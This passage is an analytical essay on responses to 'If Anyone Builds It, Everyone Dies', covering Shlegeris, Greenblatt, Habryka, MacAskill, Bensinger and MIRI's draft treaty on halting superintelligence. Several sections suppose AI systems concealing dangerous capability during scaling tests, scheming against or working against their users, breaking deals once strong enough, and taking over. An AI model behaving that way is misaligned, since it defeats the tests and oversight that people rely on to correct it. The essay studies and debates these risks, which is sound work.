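Some readers thought the complaint about the title was unfair. One commenter pointed out that the qualifier appears in the book's first chapter. They added that if nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as it is technically possible, the world will not have changed enough by then to make the title wrong. This relies on the premise that Shlegeris thinks the book avoids. Another commenter argued that both premises had become more plausible since 2021, because by 2025 language models had reached gold-medal level at the International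 Mathematical Olympiad without yet having large economic effects. That is some evidence that very capable AI can arrive before society adjusts to it. But Shlegeris's hope depends on what AI researchers learn, and they work with new systems before most of the economy does.

Days later, Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025) defended the book on LessWrong, arguing that people who expect the understanding of AI to improve dramatically do not contradict the book's thesis as worded. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly mean something broader, that everyone will die on the current course unless there is a miracle or a pause of, say, more than 15 years. Raemon conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how much methods would have to change, but he thought progress at the current rate clearly would not be enough.

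Greenblatt's point matters for the ban because the narrow thesis is easier to defend, but only the broad one rules out policies that let AI development continue.

### What might have changed by then

Shlegeris pictures superintelligence arriving in a world that already has much more powerful AIs than today's, where researchers are used to seeing their AIs do unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. He thinks the years before then offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. Mowshowitz objects in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Shlegeris never says which changes he expects.

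The review is vague about this. In the thread under Raemon's post, Shlegeris summarised his position: much will have changed by the time superintelligence is built, and although it is "definitely not obvious" that the changes mean humanity is okay, they substantially reduce the risk of an AI takeover. For specifics, he quoted Greenblatt, who expects people to have huge amounts of labour from AIs below superintelligence before anyone builds one, and some of that labour could go into alignment research. The hope is that humans can align AIs that are slightly better than humans at such research, and that those AIs could then align their successors. Greenblatt thinks this first step is much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman system. He says the plan is probably doable, but not easy, and that it won't happen by default.

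If he is right, step 3 fails even if the book's account of the field today is entirely true. The outcome then depends on whether people can trust the AIs' work and get enough of it in time.

Soares replied in the same thread. He doubts that a lot of mediocre labour would produce a solution, that finding a fault lets people fix it, or that humans can tell when the work is on the right track. He also doubts that companies would be careful enough. People used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, and Yudkowsky would argue that even an AI in a sealed box could talk its way out. Soares says that companies actually trained their AIs on internet-connected servers and tested them for danger only afterwards.

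The story about the sealed box is evidence about how companies behave, not about whether AIs could do good alignment research. Shlegeris largely agrees with Soares about the companies. Many of his own reasons for hope require every company with dangerous models to take competent safety measures, and he says it is very unclear that they will.

The years before superintelligence could also make matters worse. In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, one reader suggested that the book could have included a passage about how AIs short of superintelligence will probably change the world more in a few years than any technology ever has. These AIs might help with alignment research or negotiations between countries, and a more alarmed public might demand action. People might also form relationships with AIs and support AI rights. The reader thought this uncertainty should make anyone less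 confident that everyone will die. Another commenter liked the passage but disagreed with the conclusion, guessing that the spread of AI would create so much economic momentum that governments would find it harder to stop when they needed to.

A small disagreement about the Sable story shows what it would take for researchers to learn from weaker systems. Shlegeris thinks a real company would have increased the number of chips gradually instead of all at once. A commenter asked what difference that would make if the company went from 200 chips to 2,000, then 20,000, then 200,000. Suppose the AI starts to behave dangerously at 40,000 chips and can hide it by 200,000. The test at 20,000 shows nothing wrong because the AI isn't yet dangerous, and the test at 200,000 shows nothing wrong because the AI is hiding the problem.

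If the company doubled the number of chips each time, it would run tests at 25,600, 51,200 and 102,400. At least one of these tests might catch the AI after it became dangerous but before it could hide this. The commenter asked how confident anyone can be that doubling is gradual enough. Continuity helps only if there is a range in which an AI misbehaves visibly, the developer's steps are small enough to land in it, and someone acts on the result. Shlegeris says that even with gradual scaling, the story probably wouldn't have gone well for humanity if the company was as incautious as he expects real ones to be.

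### The weaker claim and the policy it supports

Shlegeris would "totally get behind" the claim that humanity's survival is uncertain. People may be able to prevent a takeover, but none of the reasons for thinking so is airtight. Because extinction would be so bad, society should demand that AI developers keep its probability extremely low, and they are not on track to be justifiably confident that powerful AI is safe.

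This would be severe as a regulation. Suppose a government forbade developers to build any system above a certain level of capability unless they could show that its chance of causing extinction was below one in a thousand. Even a 5 per cent chance, which is low by the standards of this debate, would be fifty times the limit. If developers are not on track to meet the standard, the rule in effect prohibits those systems until they do.

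The rule would still be much milder than the book's ban, because companies and researchers could keep working below the threshold, and it would end when somebody produced the evidence. But officials would have to choose a threshold and judge the evidence, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can yet do. Like the ban, the rule would eventually need an international agreement and some way to check compliance. So the weaker claim would support a conditional halt, possibly a long one, as well as transparency rules and testing.

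Shlegeris also places less weight on superintelligence than the book does. He sees substantial risk from AIs that are not wildly superintelligent, and thinks humans might hand control to them, willingly or not. In a footnote, he says the book's arguments that AIs would have hostile goals are much stronger for vastly superhuman AIs than for barely superhuman ones. He doesn't think a takeover would necessarily kill everyone, and he expects more deaths from an AI barely able to take over than from a vastly superior one, because the weaker AI might have to kill people to take over. A rule based on his view of the risk would therefore have to apply well before anyone built superintelligence.

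Shlegeris doesn't draw these conclusions in his review. He writes only that "relatively incremental interventions" seem much more promising to him. He also posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, where David Mathers asked for his reasoning. Rejecting the extra premise partly answers Mathers, because it means that lesser measures could work, but it doesn't show that campaigning for them would reduce the risk more than campaigning for a ban.

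In the comments on *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reader told Shlegeris that the real answer was to try to pause AI, and that a plan could have some chance of success and still be foolish. Shlegeris replied that the world would handle AI risk extremely differently if the median person shared his beliefs, although he didn't know whether "pause now" was a good description of what it would do. He agreed that the world was making a huge error by not being much more cautious. His preference for incremental measures therefore seems to be advice on what to work for in a world that doesn't share his beliefs, and he might want much stronger measures if it did.

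Soares thinks people in this position should say so more loudly. In a post that Raemon copied into the thread, he finds it weird for someone to say that a technology has a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone were stopped from building it. He was sad to see safety researchers withhold support from the book because it did not do justice to their own unpublished plans. Shlegeris denied that this was his complaint. Drake Thomas, another commenter, thought Soares had a reasonable point about writing for a broad public, but said people on LessWrong could take their shared alarm for granted and focus on their disagreements.

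Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, holds a view close to the weaker claim. He thinks it unreasonable to be 98 per cent sure of extinction on a question this complex. A probability above 20 per cent seems "highly defensible" to him, and he thinks it is enough to argue reasonably for many of the book's conclusions. He was somewhat sad that the book argued for a much harder claim than it needed for many practical purposes.

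Shlegeris said in a later comment that he now considered it a bigger problem that the book's core thesis is wrong, because people like him have to recommend the book with a warning that it is overblown and skips important steps.

### From alchemy to a moon landing

A commenter, probably Aaron Scher of MIRI, was surprised at how much Shlegeris disliked the book's third part. It seemed too demanding to the commenter to fault the book for not answering plans that nobody had published yet. Shlegeris had conceded in his review that the most thoughtful plans for having AIs do alignment research were mostly unpublished.

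Scher agrees with the book that the field is at the stage of alchemy, and says he had read or skimmed almost every AI safety paper of 2024. He thinks researchers don't have enough time to develop a mature science that avoids fatal mistakes on the first try. He thinks Shlegeris disagrees mainly about the time, because Shlegeris expects AIs to speed up the work. Scher compares this to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. He says people are right to find the idea "very crazy at first glance". After thinking about it, he finds it only moderately crazy, but he still wants anyone who hears of it to be very worried. He was glad that Greenblatt was working on better plans.

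Scher also argues that the alchemy chapter justifies a moratorium by itself, without the first part's arguments about why alignment is hard. It doesn't quite, because an immature science calls for a halt only if its mistakes may be catastrophic and irreversible. Alchemists could fail for centuries without endangering anyone outside the room. Scher therefore still needs some of steps 1 and 2, but not much. If there is even a modest chance that a badly understood superintelligence would kill everyone, the field's immaturity is a strong reason not to build one yet, and Shlegeris's weaker claim amounts to nearly the same thing.

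How the field would mature is still disputed. A moratorium would give researchers more years but deny them better AIs to study and to use as assistants. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think those AIs will be decisive, while Yudkowsky and Soares would rather wait for more intelligent humans.

Scher acknowledged that his moon-landing comparison might be wrong. The task might be more like flying a blimp on the first try, or AI might improve without any sharp jump, in which case researchers might never need a principled understanding. A similar argument took place under *The Problem*, a MIRI essay that says the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all. One participant asked whether three years of working with AIs near human level would change that conclusion, but doubted that researchers would make the necessary breakthroughs by then.

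### How long a delay

The longest exchange under Shlegeris's review appears to be between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Greenblatt. Both made the same points in Raemon's thread.

Habryka wrote that he had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things turn out well without something like coordination not to build superintelligence "for quite a while". He differs from the book in giving perhaps a 5 to 15 per cent chance that humanity gets lucky and can use somewhat superhuman AIs to arrange that coordination. He thinks that relying on this would be a terrible plan and that the obvious thing to do is not to build such systems.

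Greenblatt found this view "pretty wild". He asked whether Habryka thought it would be extremely hard to stop AIs of roughly human ability from scheming against people, or to align them well enough to take over safety work. Or, he asked, was Habryka counting a year or more of extra time for safety as coordination, and did he think that much time was very unlikely?

Habryka worried most about the feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs. He thinks that if systems anything like the present ones improved themselves at a thousand times human speed, the result would be extremely unlikely to be aligned with humanity. If the first human-level AIs were sensible, they would begin by arranging for nobody, including other AIs, to build anything much smarter. He put the chance that safety researchers would have more than a year before others caught up at about 25 per cent, so a plan that needs such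 a lead would fail about 75 per cent of the time for that reason alone. With a lot of help from AIs, people might reach a safe superintelligence in less than ten years. He considers that an insane risk, and would much rather use the AIs to coordinate a longer pause, which he thinks is much easier.

Greenblatt agreed with the 25 per cent but not with what Habryka inferred from it. Greenblatt guesses that the chance of a takeover would be around 50 per cent if AI improved at the default rate and developers spent 5 per cent of their effort at each stage on well-chosen alignment work, beyond what they would do for commercial reasons. The cases without a year's lead would then contribute about 37 percentage points of risk, rather than the 75 they would contribute if all of them were lost. That is still very high, and nobody who accepts it could claim to meet the standard in Shlegeris's weaker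 claim.

Asked for a realistic scenario, Greenblatt described the American government caring a fair amount, the leading companies cooperating, and both trying to gain several more years for safety. They would hold AIs at about the level of the best human experts, work on making them trustworthy, and only then hand over to them. Habryka answered that taking several additional years *is* coordinating not to build superintelligence for quite a while. Greenblatt accepted that their views were closer than he had thought if several years counted, though he had imagined all these steps fitting into a two-year lead.

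Greenblatt and Habryka still disagree about the length of the slowdown and about which task is harder. Greenblatt suspects that ten years would be much harder to obtain than two, and that it might be easier for aligned AIs to keep their successors aligned than for anyone to keep buying time. Habryka expects the opposite. A two-year slowdown by one country's government and companies is very different from the book's treaty, which might last eighty years, but it also goes further than transparency rules and testing.

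In Raemon's thread, Habryka asked how much alignment work anyone could get out of AIs without slowing down. Greenblatt had mentioned a million AIs working for 100 years each, and later more than 100,000 working for 20 years. Habryka asked how both figures could support the same conclusion when the second was about a fiftieth of the first. Greenblatt said he meant the first only as an example of a world far beyond current techniques. The second was perhaps his best guess at the work needed to remove most of the risk at a given level of capability, though he called his modelling "pretty shitty". Habryka still disagreed, but found the lower figure much less implausible.

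Greenblatt also admitted that he had not properly analysed whether alignment could keep up with only 5 per cent of the effort. When he worked through some examples, the situation looked worse than he had assumed, because even well-aligned AIs might struggle to improve alignment methods fast enough. He expected to raise his estimate of the risk. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought this too pessimistic. He argued that making AIs more capable will also require good judgement about results that are hard to check, so he saw no reason to expect alignment research in particular to go wrong. Greenblatt replied that researchers can measure progress in capabilities more easily. He added that if alignment research alone went wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the risk of takeover would rise by about 10 percentage points, even if capabilities research alone failed just as often.

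## Will MacAskill on incremental measures against a ban

Greenblatt and Habryka both wanted developers to slow down for at least a few years. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, isn't sure that slowing down now would help. In a short review on Twitter, he called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", but he found the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing and rejected the ban.

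The review drew more than 100,000 views and a long reply from Rob Bensinger of MIRI. MacAskill's later, fuller explanation is a better guide to his position than the review.

### Three objections

MacAskill quoted the book's demand that it become illegal, all over the Earth, for AI companies to charge ahead as they have been doing. He thought this was "extremely unlikely to happen" and could do harm if governments implemented it badly. Stopping the leading companies would give the laggards time to catch up, and if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more competitors would be in the race. He also thought the proposal distracted people from technical and governance work they could already be doing.

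The worries about feasibility and harm are objections to step 5, which says that governments can agree on a ban and enforce it with less harm than the danger itself would cause. The objection that a ban distracts from other work depends on whether step 4 is true, because neglecting that work does little harm if it could not have lowered the risk much.

MacAskill added that people who want to ban something could ban certain kinds of AI, such as systems that are trained on long tasks or act very independently. Bensinger answered that MIRI wants to stop only the race towards superintelligence, and that self-driving cars and narrow medical AI are separate issues. MacAskill would base a ban on features that inspectors might recognise, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop general progress because they think nobody can tell which advance will be fatal.

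### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger doesn't think low odds count against a new proposal. He argues that a policy will stay unlikely if everyone declines to support it because it looks unlikely, and that many ideas seem politically hopeless until they suddenly don't. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that great social change has often come from demands far outside respectable opinion, for good (the abolition of slavery) and for ill (Communism and Fascism). These cases show that such campaigns can win, but not how often they do, since few people remember the ones that failed.

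On harm, Bensinger agreed that the details of a ban need care. On distraction, he guessed that campaigning for compute monitoring and regulation doesn't much impair other safety work, unless that work involves building superintelligent machines. He also suggested that anyone who would support government intervention under some condition should say so loudly, so that others can judge whether the condition holds.

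Bensinger spent most of his reply on a position that MacAskill does not hold. He took MacAskill to be more or less calling on governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. For that plan to work, he wrote, alignment would have to be easy enough for researchers to solve in the time they had, with help from AIs too dumb to be dangerous. Careful companies would have to avoid every important mistake, and careless ones would have to become careful or be stopped without help from compute monitoring. Whoever ended up with a superintelligence would then have to use it wisely.

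Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in all of that, which leaves at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He compared this risk to loading your family onto a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. You might board it anyway if it were the only plane out of a war zone, but you would look desperately for another way out and tell everyone how bad the situation was.

Habryka objected that Bensinger was relying too heavily on one badly phrased paragraph. He guessed that MacAskill meant to reject the book's particular version of a ban, with its immediate worldwide halt and limit of eight GPUs, and that MacAskill would support compute monitoring and perhaps a conditional pause later. Shlegeris at first thought Bensinger's description was a ridiculous straw man, and asked him how he had read the words "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stood out to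 him and could have been a polite way of describing a risk of one in 10,000.

Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but he still expected most readers of the review to draw the same conclusion. That conclusion has some basis. Taken literally, MacAskill's sentence dismisses any law against AI companies charging ahead, and MacAskill later agreed that he had worded it poorly. But someone can oppose such a law without wanting a race, and Bensinger had little evidence that MacAskill wanted one.

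### What MacAskill supports

In his clarification, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, giving a range of 1 to 40 per cent. His own estimate is lower than those of Shlegeris and Greenblatt, and in an earlier podcast interview he had put it at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the exact definition. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, arguing that many technical and political measures would each help a bit, that many of them are easy wins, and that people should be pushing on most of them now.

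MacAskill is sure that governments should monitor compute. He also thinks the option to slow AI down later will be extremely valuable, and his measures include ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He would have argued only about the details if the book had called a slowdown one good strategy among many. He objects that readers will come away thinking only a worldwide ban is worth doing.

He gave three ways this could hurt. People might neglect the easier wins. They might accept bad trade-offs, such as centralising AI development so tightly that a person could use it to seize power. Or they might despair, reasoning that a ban lasting decades will never happen, so work on AI risk is pointless.

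MacAskill also described a conversation with someone who took takeover risk very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, thought that was a dumb idea that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that a magazine article by Yudkowsky was a big factor. If he is right, the article helped lose AI safety a large amount of funding, but this is a single case, and the same article might have led someone else to start giving. MacAskill is agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do good on balance by shouting their message.

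Takeover by misaligned AI is only one of MacAskill's worries. He expects humanity to mishandle the future even if alignment goes well, and he doesn't want measures against takeover to concentrate power further. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, Forethought has studied how best to design a multilateral project to build human-level AI. It regards such a project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone, and not necessarily as the ideal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects such projects on the grounds that no alliance would know how to align the AI it built.

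Before MacAskill clarified his views, Shlegeris told Bensinger what he understood them to be. Bensinger said it sounded as though MacAskill mostly agreed with the parts of MIRI's position that MIRI cares about most: that a halt would be good in principle, that AI companies are wildly irresponsible, and that governments should get involved and monitor compute extensively. Bensinger considered these points overwhelmingly more important than the exact size of the risk. He called this reading speculative because MacAskill had not confirmed it.

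They are further apart on timing, though. MacAskill goes back and forth on whether it would be better to speed up or slow down AI today, and currently leans towards thinking a speed-up is mildly good. He argues that if the intelligence explosion starts sooner, there will be fewer chips for the AIs to run on, so improvements in software alone can't go as far and the explosion will be more drawn out. Society would also notice the danger earlier and have longer to invest in aligning more powerful systems. One commenter replied that even a slow explosion accelerates, and that starting one before anyone knows how to align AIs could mean losing control gradually.

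The difficulty for MacAskill is that the option to slow down later may not remain available. MIRI's draft treaty points out that chips spread further every year, and that governments may start building secret facilities as they realise what is at stake. It adds that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as control training. Anyone who wants the option to slow down later therefore has a reason to start tracking chips now, even if they want development to continue in the meantime. MacAskill can consistently accept this because he supports monitoring.

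### Who has to show what

Bensinger had said that MIRI considers present safety research insufficient, but denied that it considers the research irrelevant to superintelligence. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do is insufficient, including work done with the help of AIs close to human level and work done in any extra time they manage to gain. The book's claim that only a worldwide moratorium would meaningfully change the risk, even in expectation, depends on that confidence, and he still did not see the case for it.

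This is close to Shlegeris's complaint that the book hardly argues for its extra premise, that changes in the world before superintelligence won't save anyone. Both men expect the most useful period to be when AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which the book passes over. Like Greenblatt, MacAskill hopes that each AI will help to align the next, though MacAskill's chain starts with an AI slightly below human level. The time available for this depends on how fast AIs improve AI. His best guess is that once AIs fully automate AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years at the current rate. He puts the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

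He also hopes people could gain time by making deals with somewhat misaligned AIs. An AI that dislikes risk might prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on taking over. Bensinger replied that this works only while taking over is the riskier choice. As the AI gains options, leaving humans in charge may become the greater risk, since humans could build a rival AI. An AI that doesn't value promises for their own sake would also have no reason to keep one once it had the power to break it. These are good reasons to distrust a permanent deal, but MacAskill needs only a temporary one, which holds while the AI is too weak to be sure of winning.

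Bensinger expects the chain to produce basically no alignment progress if companies race ahead. He thinks a slightly superhuman AI that people asked for help with alignment would behave in one of four ways:

- It admits that it is stumped too.
- It sees that helping is against its interests, and either holds back or works against its users.
- It is confidently wrong, as its human colleagues would have been.
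- It visibly gets nowhere.

Bensinger leaves out the case MacAskill is counting on, in which the AI makes some real progress that humans can check. His reason is that doing much better than patching faults one by one would require a deep understanding of how intelligence works, and an AI smart enough to supply that understanding would probably also be smart enough to notice that its own goals differ from ours. He may be right, but he offers this as a guess, and nobody has tested it on an AI that capable.

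Every year people say that AIs may soon transform alignment research, and they can keep saying it. He also asked what evidence would show that the approach was failing, how early it would arrive, and whether governments would still have time to respond if they had not started preparing a halt. MacAskill should answer, because a policy of many small measures has no obvious point at which its supporters would have to admit that it had failed.

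One commenter reversed MacAskill's challenge, asking why anyone should be so confident that the available work is *sufficient* and a moratorium therefore unnecessary. The commenter doubted that the easier wins counted as wins, since they would probably not bring the risk below 50 per cent, let alone to a comfortable 0.1 per cent. Another commenter asked how MacAskill's small measures would add up to several decades of delay or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and why those measures couldn't include proposing a plan that would actually work.

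The two challenges are less symmetrical than they look, because Yudkowsky and Soares have the heavier burden. They say incremental measures achieve almost nothing. MacAskill doesn't claim that the measures would make AI safe. His argument only requires that they lower the risk by more than the same effort would if it went into campaigning for a ban. But if the question is what the world should do, rather than what one activist should work on, the commenter's standard is the right one, because cutting the chance of a takeover from 20 to 15 per cent would still leave it unacceptably high.

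In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms says he got a lot out of MacAskill's review and broadly liked it, but he rejects its bottom line. He thinks one of the main differences between more pessimistic people like himself and less pessimistic people like MacAskill is how incompetent they expect humans to be. But incompetence counts against both incremental measures and a ban, because companies may bungle their safety measures and regulators may bungle a treaty.

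### A chain of five chances

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes MacAskill's side in an essay against the book. He quotes the "kitchen sink" passage approvingly and worries that the book will lead readers to pursue a ban and treat everything else as futile. He thinks alignment research is hugely important and that the world should be doing much more.

He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent, and he shows his working. He gives a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents at all. If somebody does, he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training gives them acceptable goals. If it doesn't, there is a 70 per cent chance that more sophisticated methods will. If those fail too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that an AI goes wrong dramatically before it can win, and that people then shut the technology down. And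 if even that doesn't happen, there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is simply unable to defeat humanity. Everyone loses only if all five fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 per cent.

He considers himself a rosy optimist compared with others who have studied the subject, but he still finds the result insane. He compares it to the risk of dying in a car driven by a ten-year-old.

The arithmetic is a useful corrective to near-certainty. MacAskill notes that even if each stage had a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, all five would go wrong only 59 per cent of the time. But the product is very sensitive to its inputs. A reader who gave the two alignment stages a 40 per cent chance of success each and the shutdown 20 per cent would get about 21 per cent, eight times his figure. The probabilities for later stages should also assume that the earlier ones have failed. If ordinary training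 has failed to give AIs acceptable goals, alignment is harder than he expects, and this should lower his confidence in the more sophisticated methods.

His fourth stage matters most for the ban. He expects warning shots, perhaps larger than Chernobyl, and thinks governments would shut the technology down if an AI took over a city or helped kill millions with a bioweapon. Without that stage, his estimate rises to 6.5 per cent. Much of his optimism therefore depends on governments doing what the book asks, but later and in a hurry. That is a reason to prepare for a ban, even for someone who would not impose one today.

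Harms also wrote a reply to the blogger, calling him smart and clearly engaging in good faith, and said he got the most important part right.

### An example with numbers

An illustrative calculation shows how the size of the risk and the value of incremental measures combine. None of the figures comes from MacAskill or MIRI.

Suppose the risk is 95 per cent, and a given amount of effort on incremental measures would cut it by one percentage point. The same effort on campaigning for a ban has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a ban would cut the risk to 10 per cent. The campaign then cuts the risk by 0.05 × (95 − 10) = 4.25 points on average, so it is the better choice.

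Now suppose the risk is 20 per cent, incremental measures would remove 5 points, and a successful ban would cut the risk to 5 per cent. The campaign removes 0.05 × (20 − 5) = 0.75 points, far less than the incremental measures. But if those measures would remove only half a point, the campaign is again the better option, although the risk is still 20 per cent.

| Risk without new policy | Removed by incremental measures | Removed by a ban campaign, on average |
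|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 point | 4.25 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.75 points |
| 20% | 0.5 points | 0.75 points |

The incremental measures remove about a hundredth of the risk in the first row and a quarter in the second. That difference does more to change which option is better than the fall in risk from 95 to 20. If the measures also removed a quarter of the risk in the first row, they would be worth almost 24 points, more than the campaign. On these assumptions, incremental measures are better than the campaign at either level of risk if they remove more than about 4 or 5 per cent of it.

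So step 4 matters as well as the size of the risk. MacAskill said he knew of nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to lower it. He granted that this view was logically possible, and the third row of the table shows a mild version of it.

The example also shows that the better policy can be the worse one to campaign for. In the second row, the risk would be 5 per cent if governments adopted the ban, against 15 per cent with the incremental measures, but the ban has only a 5 per cent chance of adoption. A reader who puts that chance at 50 per cent should favour campaigning for the ban, because the campaign would then lower the expected risk by 7.5 points.

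The calculation assumes that the two efforts compete for the same people and money, and that a failed campaign does no harm. Any harm from failure would count in the other 95 per cent of cases. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, a failure that raised it by only 0.8 points would cancel the campaign's average benefit. If the risk is 95 per cent, a failure would have to raise it to about 99.5 per cent to do so. People who are nearly certain of extinction therefore have much less reason than MacAskill to worry about a ban going wrong.

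### Whether a ban would make things worse

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is MIRI's fuller draft treaty. They share MacAskill's worry about laggards. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

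For this reason, their treaty begins with a coalition led by both powers, which would form the first Executive Council. The coalition would cut off outsiders' supply of AI chips and chipmaking machines, and could then impose sanctions and take stronger measures. MacAskill's objection is therefore sound against a ban that binds only the leaders, but nobody at MIRI proposes such a ban.

Laggards inside the treaty are a harder case. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so nobody could legally repeat even that run when the treaty took effect. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a laggard could train a model as capable as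 R1 within the limit after about fifteen months.

The same trend would undermine the inspections. The treaty would put any group of more than 16 advanced chips into a monitored facility. After a year of progress at the usual rate, five or six chips could do the work of 16, and after three years a single chip could. Sudden advances make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress. So they, like Yudkowsky and Soares, would also ban research into better methods, though they regret having to propose it.

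Whether laggards would catch up therefore depends on whether the research ban holds, and MIRI's own people are not sure it would. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, and on the small number of people with the skills to do the research, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research.

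Checking what chips are doing is not a solved problem either. Scher describes several approaches, all at an early stage:

- The chips could report their own work. But their owner may be a state with the skill to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. In a large training run the groups must exchange results after every step, while chips that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate. A tight limit would make training very inefficient and leave ordinary use possible, unless engineers found ways to train with less communication.
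- Owners could declare what they had run, and inspectors could repeat a small sample on other machines to see whether the results matched.

MacAskill's worry also depended on development resuming too early. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until alignment researchers had several years of success and experts agreed that the methods worked. They admit the treaty might not last that long. A covert project could force leaders to choose between letting it run and abandoning the treaty to race against it.

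The draft makes that moment more dangerous by leaving existing chips intact, since a state that abandoned the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they thought it better balanced political viability and effectiveness, so they eased one of MacAskill's worries but worsened another. They also list other drawbacks: the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets.

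MIRI concedes that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but thinks the present course is much riskier, because an aligned superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That argument should matter more to MacAskill than to MIRI, because it applies only if somebody aligns a superintelligence, which he considers likely and MIRI doesn't.

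*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* develops the objection that the ban could do harm, from the point of view of someone who puts the chance of disaster between 10 and 90 per cent. The ban might not prevent superintelligence, only change who builds it, from a known company to an underground laboratory. Companies might race harder as a ban came closer, to finish first. A ban on publishing AI research might also stop safety research, because the two overlap. The post quotes Soares, who in 2023 encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI's capabilities.

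A commenter defended MIRI's plans on each point, arguing that a moratorium would make a secret project less likely because it would have trouble getting chips, although a badly designed moratorium might make an existing project more likely to win. The prospect of a ban might cause some recklessness to happen sooner, but AIs would be weaker then, and companies might also behave better in the hope of avoiding a ban. Much safety research could stay public, and people could do the rest in secret, as they do with nuclear weapons.

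The commenter and the post's author eventually traced their disagreement to how hard superintelligence is to build. The author thinks it is relatively easy, so someone with few resources might finish the job once the large companies stopped. In that case, MacAskill's fear about laggards is well founded and inspectors could do little about it. The commenter expects superintelligence to need a great many chips, which would give governments real control through the chip supply. Progress in algorithms slowly reduces the number of chips needed, which is an argument for acting early or for not relying on chips at all.

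### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues largely concede MacAskill's point about feasibility. They write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough as of mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They hope that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make them act, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other industries over risks hundreds of times less likely.

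This argument is stronger as a case for what governments should do than as a prediction of what they will do, because Alexander's account of why people shrug off a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe applies to ministers too. But the argument makes the case for a treaty less dependent on near-certainty of catastrophe than the book does. A government that believed the risk was 10 per cent, and doubted that lesser measures could reduce it much, would have a reason to sign.

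The separate parts of such a treaty have precedents. Scher points to the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear arms, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He uses them to show that the idea is not absurd, but warns against concluding that it would be easy. Governments own the nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. Most people already saw nuclear weapons as dangerous, whereas AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. The market for the ozone-destroying chemicals was worth around $10 billion when governments banned them, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, but the companies that could lose money from an AI ban are clearly far richer.

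Unlike a nuclear arsenal, which gives its owner an advantage, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too. That difference might help, though it deters only leaders who believe it.

The heads of the AI companies have warned about the dangers of AI while continuing to develop it. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who once called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen with or without him. If the others reason as Musk does, each sees little gain in stopping alone but might be glad to stop if the rest had to, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they would resist a treaty.

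Worry about AI grew in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but worry alone doesn't produce demand for a treaty. When Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he hadn't said what anyone should do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares do answer that question, by proposing a ban. MacAskill's answer, a set of incremental measures, is harder to reduce to a slogan.

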